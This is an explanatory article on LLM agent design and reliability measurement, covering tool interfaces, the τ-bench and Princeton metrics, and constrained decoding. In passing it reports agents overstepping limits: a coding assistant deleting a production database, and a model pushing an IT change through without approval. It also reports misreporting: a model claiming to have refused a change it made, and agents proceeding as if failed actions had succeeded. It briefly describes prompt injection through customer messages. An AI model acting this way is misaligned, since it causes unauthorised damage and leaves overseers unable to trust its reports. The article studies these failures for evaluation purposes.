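# Reliable LLM agents: constrained tool interfaces and autonomous operation compared

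## What separates a constrained agent from an autonomous one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. On its own, it can only write. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions through software and seeing their results, so it can search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research. Some agents can take only a few kinds of action, in an order set by a programmer, while others are given a goal and a computer and decide which steps to take.

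The designer of an agent makes at least three separate decisions about its freedom: which actions are available, who picks the next step, and which actions need permission. A system can be strict on one and lax on another, so the usual labels, "constrained" for tightly limited systems and "autonomous" for free-running ones, don't describe a single scale.

### The agent loop

The model interacts with the outside world only through the harness, an ordinary program that runs the loop, executes the model's actions and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as listing the files in a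 folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the full extended prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes an example run. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, which now pass. The fourth turn contains only a reply to the user, which ends the loop. Nobody set the number of turns in advance. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but a cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit.

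All the information a model has about the current task is in its context, the text it receives at each step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the context at step $t$ as the history of observations and actions so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives the probability of each action given that history. A misread result at step three therefore stays in the context and influences every later step. The context also has a maximum length. Bolin notes that an agent could exceed it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one. Anthropic warns that when its SDK summarises a conversation in this way, specific instructions from early on may not survive, so an agent could lose a spending limit it was given at the start.

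A tool request is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness can refuse the request or hold it until a person approves it, and neither safeguard depends on the model behaving well.

### Three separate choices

The first decision is the choice of tool interface, the set of ways an agent can act on its environment. The narrowest interface consists of typed tools, which are named functions with declared argument types. The model requests one by writing a structured tool call, data that fits the tool's schema (a machine-readable description of its arguments). Developers can write these tools themselves or use external ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Programmatic tool calling is wider because the model writes a program, though the program can act only by calling an approved set of typed tools. The widest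 interface is a shell, a command line through which the agent can run arbitrary commands and code.

An agent can have only typed tools and still be able to do almost anything if one of those tools accepts arbitrary shell commands. Codex, for example, declares its shell as a function like any other, with a schema whose one required argument is the command to execute. The limits on such an agent come from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its commands can reach. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

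In a workflow, code written beforehand fixes the order of steps, and the model carries out some of them. In an autonomous agent, the model chooses each next step and decides when to stop. Anthropic's December 2024 essay *Building effective agents* popularized this distinction. It describes workflows as running "through predefined code paths" and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The developer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Building effective agents*, welcomed the distinction because most people who talked about "agents" had a private definition and assumed that everyone shared it. Many systems fall between the two. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and places most real applications in the middle, with a fixed sequence of steps, some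 of which delegate work to an agent.

Agents also differ in which actions need permission. A harness can execute every request immediately, or it can ask a person to approve some of them first. OpenAI's documentation for Codex treats this as separate from the sandbox. The sandbox sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask before going further. By default, OpenAI turns network access off and typically confines the agent to the current workspace. The two controls are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's SDK, for example, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that run without asking. A tool missing from the list is still available, and a developer who wants to block it needs another setting.

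Measurements on real products support separating what a system may do from who must agree to it. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for measuring who holds which powers in an agent system, found that the Full Access setting in Codex only slightly changes what the system as a whole may do, but greatly changes who must agree, because it concentrates authority in the assistant. The system's total powers presumably change little because the user could already approve most of those actions. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, adding a second model as reviewer increased the number of parties that had to take part in an action without changing the system's total powers.

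The terms have no settled definitions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts permissions as part of an agent's "action space" and uses "autonomy" only for how independently the agent acts without human intervention. An agent that plans its whole job but pauses for approval at every step has low autonomy by that definition, yet it is a full agent by Anthropic's. So a claim that autonomous agents are unreliable might be about the lack of human approval or about letting the model make the plan, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

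### One refund, built four ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The shop pays refunds within 30 days of delivery. Its programmers have built four typed tools: `find_orders(email)`, `get_order(order_id)`, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` and `send_reply(text)`. Either kind of system could plausibly handle the case. Anthropic's essay uses refund requests to illustrate a workflow that sorts messages into fixed processes, but it also lists customer support, including refunds, as a promising job for agents.

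| Design | Actions available | Who picks the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow with typed tools | The four functions | The shop's code |
| Autonomous agent with typed tools | The four functions | The model, one call at a time |
| Program over typed tools | The four functions, called from a program | The model, by writing the program |
| Autonomous agent with a shell and database access | Any command or query that the sandbox and the agent's credentials allow | The model, one command at a time |

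In the workflow, the model labels the message as a refund request and picks out the order number. Code then fetches the order, checks the delivery date and pays the refund, after which the model drafts a reply and code sends it. Only a workflow guarantees that every case on this path goes through the same steps in the same order. The programmers could enforce the date check without a workflow by putting it inside `issue_refund`, which would bind any agent limited to that tool. But a check inside a tool can only block wrong actions, not ensure that the model takes the right ones, such as sending the reply. The workflow is weak where nobody wrote a branch, such as when the customer gives no order number or the kettle came in a gift set with a single price. The message then goes to a person or, worse, down the wrong branch.

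An autonomous agent with the same tools could search by email address, find two kettles, ask which one is cracked and work out a fair partial refund. It can adapt its steps to a conversation that nobody foresaw. It could also refund both kettles, or tell the customer that the money is on its way without having issued it. A single call can do no more harm than the same call in the workflow, since `issue_refund` is the same function, but the number of calls and the orders they affect now depend on the model.

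The program over typed tools is most useful for larger jobs. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the kettle, and the customer, who runs a chain of cafés, has bought it in forty separate orders. The model can write a short program that fetches the orders, keeps those containing the kettle, computes each amount exactly and pays the refunds. An agent making one call at a time could reach the same result, but the program handles loops, conditions and arithmetic in code, inside one action, without passing each result through the context. However, a mistake in the filter may affect all forty orders before the model sees any output. The design also resembles a workflow, because code fixes the order of the steps once the program starts, but the model wrote that code seconds earlier and nobody at the shop has read it.

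Suppose the customer writes back that the refund never arrived, but `issue_refund` reports that the shop has already paid. No design built on the four tools can resolve this. An agent with a shell and database access could query the payments table, read the payment service's logs, find that the money went to a closed account and write a script to send it again. It can repair a fault that nobody built a tool for. But it could also add a row directly to the refunds table, bypassing the date check in `issue_refund`, or delete the table. The customer's message is also part of the context, which makes prompt injection possible. This is text in material an agent reads that is written to make it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker who succeeds against an agent limited to the four tools might get an undeserved refund or see another customer's orders, while one who succeeds against an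 agent with a shell gets access to everything that agent's credentials allow.

The shop can add a permission rule to any of these, such as requiring staff to approve refunds above $100. With typed tools, the harness checks the `amount` field against the limit, and it can do the same for each call that a program makes. A shell command has no such field, so although developers can write rules for shells (Anthropic's SDK lets them pre-approve commands that match a pattern, such as those beginning with `npm`), it is much harder to detect that a database statement amounts to a refund of $140.

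### From ReAct to late 2026

The loop took its familiar form in October 2022 with ReAct. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google language model, a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and observations. A thought adds to the context but doesn't change the environment. For question answering, the model chose every step, but its tool interface allowed only three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

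ReAct's results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning without any actions. On the fact-checking test FEVER, ReAct led by 60.9% to 56.3%. In a sample of HotpotQA failures sorted by hand, invented facts explained 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which often involved the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. This happened with only three harmless actions available, so a narrow tool interface does not prevent looping. The ReAct loop has stayed in use, although the paper's explanation of its success has been challenged. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced performance in household text games to the close resemblance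 between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action.

Two open-source projects, AutoGPT (30 March 2023) and BabyAGI (2 April), then brought the loop to a mass audience. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, both repeatedly prompted existing models such as GPT-4 towards a goal the user supplied, with no fixed end and without training a model. BabyAGI divided the work among four prompted roles, which carried out a task, gathered relevant context, created new tasks and reordered the list. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that its first version did not execute its responses, and that the continuous loops could quickly run up large bills. AutoGPT could act on the internet, but by default it waited for the user's "yes" before each step. An optional continuous mode removed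 this approval step, and Latent Space thought that mode "very likely to go wrong".

In early autonomous agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes finish a few, but it often lost track of what it was doing. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) cites an early reviewer whose BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of moving on to the second. The article suggests that the cause was compounding error, a problem that Stephane Ross and Drew Bagnell explained in 2011 after Ross had trained a neural network to copy his driving in a video game. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to get back there. A small drift put it in unfamiliar territory, where it made a larger mistake. A language model that has mostly learned by imitating documents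 may also have few examples of how to recover from mistakes, and an agent loop feeds each of its mistakes back to it. The driving example is an analogy and not a test of AutoGPT, but it is consistent with how these agents failed.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) reports results for an agent that offers the model each permitted action as a tool. With GPT-4, the agent completed 48.5% of 134 household text games, compared with 30.6% for a smaller model that had learned from demonstrations. On a simulated shopping site it scored 24% against 22.7%, a difference of less than one task out of fifty. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero on the shopping tasks because it could not produce responses in the required format.

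That same month, OpenAI addressed the format problem directly with function calling. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models fine-tuned to recognise when a function was needed and to write its arguments as structured data, while the developer's own code still executed the function. In effect, these models had learned in training to produce the action step that ReAct had elicited with examples. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output could lead a model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before a model made a purchase or sent an email.

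A better format did not reduce drift, and by the end of 2023 most people had given up on AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Understanding AI credits the recovery largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives feedback on whether it succeeded, so it encounters its own mistakes during training. AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on such methods during 2024, and coding and research agents that could consistently finish many-step jobs began to appear in the second half of that year. Anthropic's essay dates from this period, which may explain its caution. Anthropic told developers to start with the simplest system that works and warned that autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for compounding errors. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that early GPT-4 agents succeeded on only 14% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses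 realistic websites. As of late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

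## How is an agent's reliability measured?

The 14% that early GPT-4 agents scored on WebArena is an average success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task. Most agent benchmarks report only this number. It gives a fair idea of how much work an agent will complete, but a shop that wants an agent to handle refunds also needs to know how consistent the agent is and how serious its failures could be. An agent that correctly refunds a cracked kettle today may refuse the same request tomorrow, and a failure may be anything from a confusing reply to a mistaken $2,000 payout.

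### Success on every attempt

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts can differ in how consistently they solve the same task. Suppose the first has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while the second always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. If a benchmark runs each task once, both score about 90%. If it runs each task eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of tasks, and the second does so on 90%.

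The second agent is much easier to work with. Once the shop learns that it fails on, say, gift sets with a single price, staff can handle those and leave the rest to the agent. The first agent could fail on any task, so staff would have to check everything. It is better only where somebody can recognise a correct result and easily try again, because it will eventually solve any task.

Researchers have a measure for each situation. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a given task and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, then for independent attempts

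$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right].$$

Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the average success rate. With k = 8, an agent that has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 90% on both. pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can pick out a working program from several candidates. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024) for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to get it right every time.

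Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimates are then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The second fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, it gives a pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%, although $0.9^8$ is 43%. An agent with a true 90% chance of success will often succeed in all ten runs by luck and score 100%. The formula deliberately gives nine out of ten a low score to offset this, so that the average over many tasks is correct. It needs at least k runs per task, so a study with five runs per task can't report pass^8.

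For an average success rate $m$, pass^k lies between $m^k$, if every task has the same success rate, and $m$, if the agent always solves the same tasks. Its position in that range shows how the agent's failures are spread across tasks. In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had the same success rate and 61% if the agent had always solved the same tasks. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks dependably, but much of its average came from tasks it solved only on some runs.

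τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent gets typed tools for reading and changing a database, along with a written policy. A second language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The conversation itself can take any course, and the simulated customer words things differently each time, so pass^k here also reflects how well the agent copes with variations in the conversation. The test can miss some policy violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still pass.

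pass^k also treats all failures alike. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors that agents made on the airline tasks. One refunded $200 for a delay when the rules said $100. Another charged $2,010, to the wrong payment method, to a customer whose budget was $1,000. Each counts as one failed run, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

### The four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, February 2026) presents a broader set of measures, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics.

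Consistency is how far an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, each task gets a score of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on it, and one that approves it in four scores 0.36. Over many runs, the 90%-on-everything agent would score 0.64 and the agent with fixed failures 1. Always failing also earns a 1, so the metric means little without accuracy beside it. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents completes 16.7% of tasks and still has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at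 0.80. The group also compares which kinds of action an agent takes, the order it takes them in, and how much time and money it uses.

This formula replaces a faulty one in the preprint, which gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanied the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but those figures came from the old formula and are too low. The dashboard now shows 0.55 to 0.87. The new formula still gives somewhat high scores at five runs per task. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

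Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The altered conditions are reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, for example whether the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. A shop would need an agent with good discrimination to pass only the doubtful refunds to staff. The overall predictability score is one minus the average squared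 gap between confidence and outcome (the Brier score), which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks set constraints, and how bad the results are. The score is

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves safety out. Rabanser and colleagues explain that safety violations are a "tail phenomenon", which averaging would hide. If an agent does something catastrophic in one task out of a hundred, its safety score is 0.99. In a four-way average, that would lower the total by a quarter of one point out of a hundred, less than a slight wobble in running costs. They therefore treat safety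 as a separate, hard constraint. One of their motivating cases is the coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions.

Similarly, a single safety test will usually miss an occasional failure. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on simulated business tasks and compared the database before and after each run, counting irreversible changes outside the agent's remit as damage. No model caused damage on every run of any task. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, where it pushed through an IT change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the behaviour 84% of the time, and it would take 18 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate is rough because it comes from only 32 runs, and Khurdi had labelled the runs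 with this model exploratory in advance, but the same calculation can be used for any occasional failure.

Khurdi also found that one family of models made the forbidden change while claiming to have refused. A judge reading the transcript would have scored those runs as safe. Princeton's safety scores come from GPT-4o, which also judges each run by its record, so they may miss such violations.

### What the Princeton study found

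The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 released over 24 months, the latest of them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that people find simple but that require an assistant to browse the web, read files, run code and combine the results. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero. Outcomes still varied, partly because of rounding differences and changing server loads. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and gave every tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or server error.

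Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. Outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

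Most models handled technical faults well but reworded requests badly. The result for faults is weaker than it looks, because in the paper's pseudocode the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with rising odds of success. If the experiment ran that way, only about one fault in ten reached the agent, or 2% of all calls. Sensitivity to rewording varied by model and was worse on GAIA than on τ-bench. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a different web search and cause errors in every later step.

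"Small" improvements in reliability are hard to judge against gains in accuracy because the scales differ. On the dashboard, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five tasks in six already gets 0.69, partly because every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so reliability had less room to rise than accuracy. The individual metrics are better evidence. Discrimination scores run from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the lack of progress on that metric is real. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

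Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. τ-bench agents had only a fixed set of typed tools, while GAIA agents could browse the web and run code, but the tasks and the harness also differed, so these results can't isolate the effect of constraining the tools. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured nature may explain the difference, but they caution that task difficulty, the evaluation method or other factors may also contribute. The comparison also provides no evidence about workflows, because the model chose every step in both benchmarks. A fair test would give the same tasks to the same model through different interfaces.

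### When the benchmark is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If the key marks the correct action as a failure, an agent that takes that action in all eight runs scores zero on both pass@8 and pass^8 but gets full marks for consistency. It also looks overconfident, since it reports high confidence in answers that are marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the cleaned one, accuracy was much higher on the cleaned tasks and predictability improved more than any other dimension, while consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. GPT-4o's original score of about 35% on the airline tasks came from the faulty set, so it probably understates what the model could do.

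Other flaws make agents look better than they are. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. It found 15 errors in tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing output file. Most of these flaws would have been hard to spot earlier because weaker agents never got far enough to encounter them. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their own working directory or in copies of the benchmark online. Princeton blocked these routes for the final version of its study.

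A benchmark score also measures the model and its harness together. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of tasks in the Codex harness and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness, with the same reasoning setting. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles.

### Newer models and tests

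Higher accuracy can make an agent more consistent without making it better at judging whether it has succeeded. Nadgir and colleagues repeatedly ran five OpenAI models on CORE-Bench, where the best agents now complete nearly all the tasks, and found that the more accurate models were also more consistent. This is largely arithmetic, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and with an average success rate of 93%, outcome consistency can't fall below about 0.74. Predictability was still poor. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues had earlier found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, so whether agents overestimate or underestimate their success depends on the test, and a shop still can't rely on an agent to flag its own doubtful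 cases.

Whether unpredictable failures matter depends on how rare they are. At 99% accuracy, an agent handling 1,000 refund requests a day for a shop would mishandle about ten of them without warning. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%.

Current models fall far short of that on harder work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to τ-bench with 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, and employee support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a simulated user talks to an agent with typed tools, and a program checks the final records, including for changes the agent should not have made. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts at 47.5%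 of the tasks (its pass^20). If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Opus 5 therefore resembles the agent with fixed failures, and a business could learn which half of the work to give it. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, averaged 51.7%, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success and second on pass^20, so a business might choose a different model for the same job depending on which measure it uses.

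Tests in other fields show the same gap. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program inside a game engine, the share of tasks solved in all five runs is about 31 percentage points lower than the share solved in at least one. Ranking models by success on all five runs instead of on a single attempt changes their order little (rank correlation 0.90). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. When several models repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

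Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks that require a series of decisions, with three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, labelled "divert", 11 of the agents failed at least one attempt at every task, and the best agent solved 11% of the tasks on all three attempts. The failures recurred when the agents tried the same tasks again, so retrying would be a poor remedy. On another group, labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it solved each task either on every attempt or on none.

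The newer evidence qualifies Princeton's finding that agents handle technical faults well. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their most visible symptom. In about 80% of these runs, on average across models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results are compatible because an agent can get past a timeout by trying again, but it needs a different plan when a booking doesn't allow changes.

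Later models are still clearly inconsistent, but none of these later tests repeats the full Princeton set of metrics, so the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy covers only models released up to May 2026. Princeton reports that two of the models added for the final version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Small differences between agents on any of these benchmarks deserve little trust. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work on a coding benchmark in which small reported improvements were comparable to the evaluation noise. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points, and repeated runs don't enlarge the sample of tasks. Even with 507 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error in Li and colleagues' results is close to two points, too large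 to separate Claude Opus 5 at 66.5% from GPT-5.4 at 65.4%.

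## How does a structured tool call work, and which errors does it prevent?

Because a structured tool call is data, ordinary code can check it before carrying it out. This completely prevents some errors, such as a refund of "forty dollars" where the payment system needs a number, but not others, such as a refund on the wrong order.

### One refund from request to result

Before the model sees the customer's message, the harness puts a definition of every tool into its context. The shop's definition of `issue_refund` might look like this, with a reason added to the two arguments from the earlier example:

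```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order. Look up the order first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^K-[0-9]{4}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 100},
      "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
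    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The name and description are plain text for the model to read. The rest is a schema, which requires three arguments and forbids any others. An order number is the letter K, a hyphen and four digits. The amount must be above 0 and at most 100, since staff handle larger refunds, and the reason must be one of three words. After looking up the order for the cracked kettle, the model writes:

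```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "K-4821", "amount": 40, "reason": "damaged"}}
```

The harness parses this text and checks it against the schema, a step called validation. If the call matches, the harness runs the shop's function and adds the result to the context, such as `{"status": "refunded"}`, and the model can then tell the customer. If the model had written `"amount": "40 dollars"`, validation would have failed before any payment code ran. The harness would have returned an error naming the field and the expected type, and the model could have corrected the call. A timeout during the payment is more dangerous, because a second attempt could pay twice.

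Models make formatting errors when nothing enforces the schema. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested four models on writing JSON to a given schema. The best of the three open models, Qwen-2.5 7B, had a validation error rate of 18%. Common faults included unparseable text, wrong types and values outside the permitted list.

A schema can also make a field required only under certain conditions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (August 2026) compares two definitions of a bank-transfer tool. In the first, the rule that transfers above $10,000 need an approval code appears only in the description, so a call without the code passes validation. In the second, an if/then rule requires the code above that amount, and the server rejects a call without it before it reaches the ledger. The rule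 checks only that the call contains the expected code, not that anybody approved the transfer. The demonstration's schema includes the valid code, and a real bank would have to verify the authorisation on its own server, according to the article.

### How constrained decoding works

Validation catches a malformed call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing one in the first place.

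A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one of them. Constrained decoding adds a filter, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls a completion engine:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
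2. At each step, it checks which tokens could come next in some valid output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It draws the next token from what remains and returns to step 2. The token that ends the output is legal only once the output is complete.

In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the probability of token $s_t$ after the text $s_{<t}$ becomes

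$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of legal tokens, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to legal tokens.

Suppose the model has written the refund call as far as `"reason": "` and that each possible reason is a single token.

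| Next token | Model's probability | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| `damaged` | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| `broken` | 0.30 | 0 |
| `late` | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| `wrong_item` | 0.05 | 0.07 |

"Broken" is a sensible reason, but it isn't on the shop's list, so the model can't write it. After `damaged`, the model can only write a closing quotation mark and the closing braces, then end the output. At every step the text so far is the beginning of some valid call, and the model can stop only when the call is complete, so the finished output has to parse. A limit on output length can still cut a call off halfway, and some engines support only part of JSON Schema, so the harness should validate the result anyway.

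The filter can also hide an error. Suppose the shop starts issuing five-digit order numbers and nobody updates the schema. The customer's order is K-48217, but after `K-4821` the filter allows only the closing quotation mark, so the call names order K-4821, which may belong to another customer. Without the filter, the model would probably have written the full number, and validation would have rejected it with an error that someone could investigate.

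### Do forced formats harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved reasoning problems less accurately when they had to reason inside a JSON schema. The company .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison with unconstrained models was unfair. Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they disagree about which reduces accuracy more.

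*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it reduced it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement caused the larger drop on 200 grade-school maths problems, with the models' separate reasoning mode switched off. Asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

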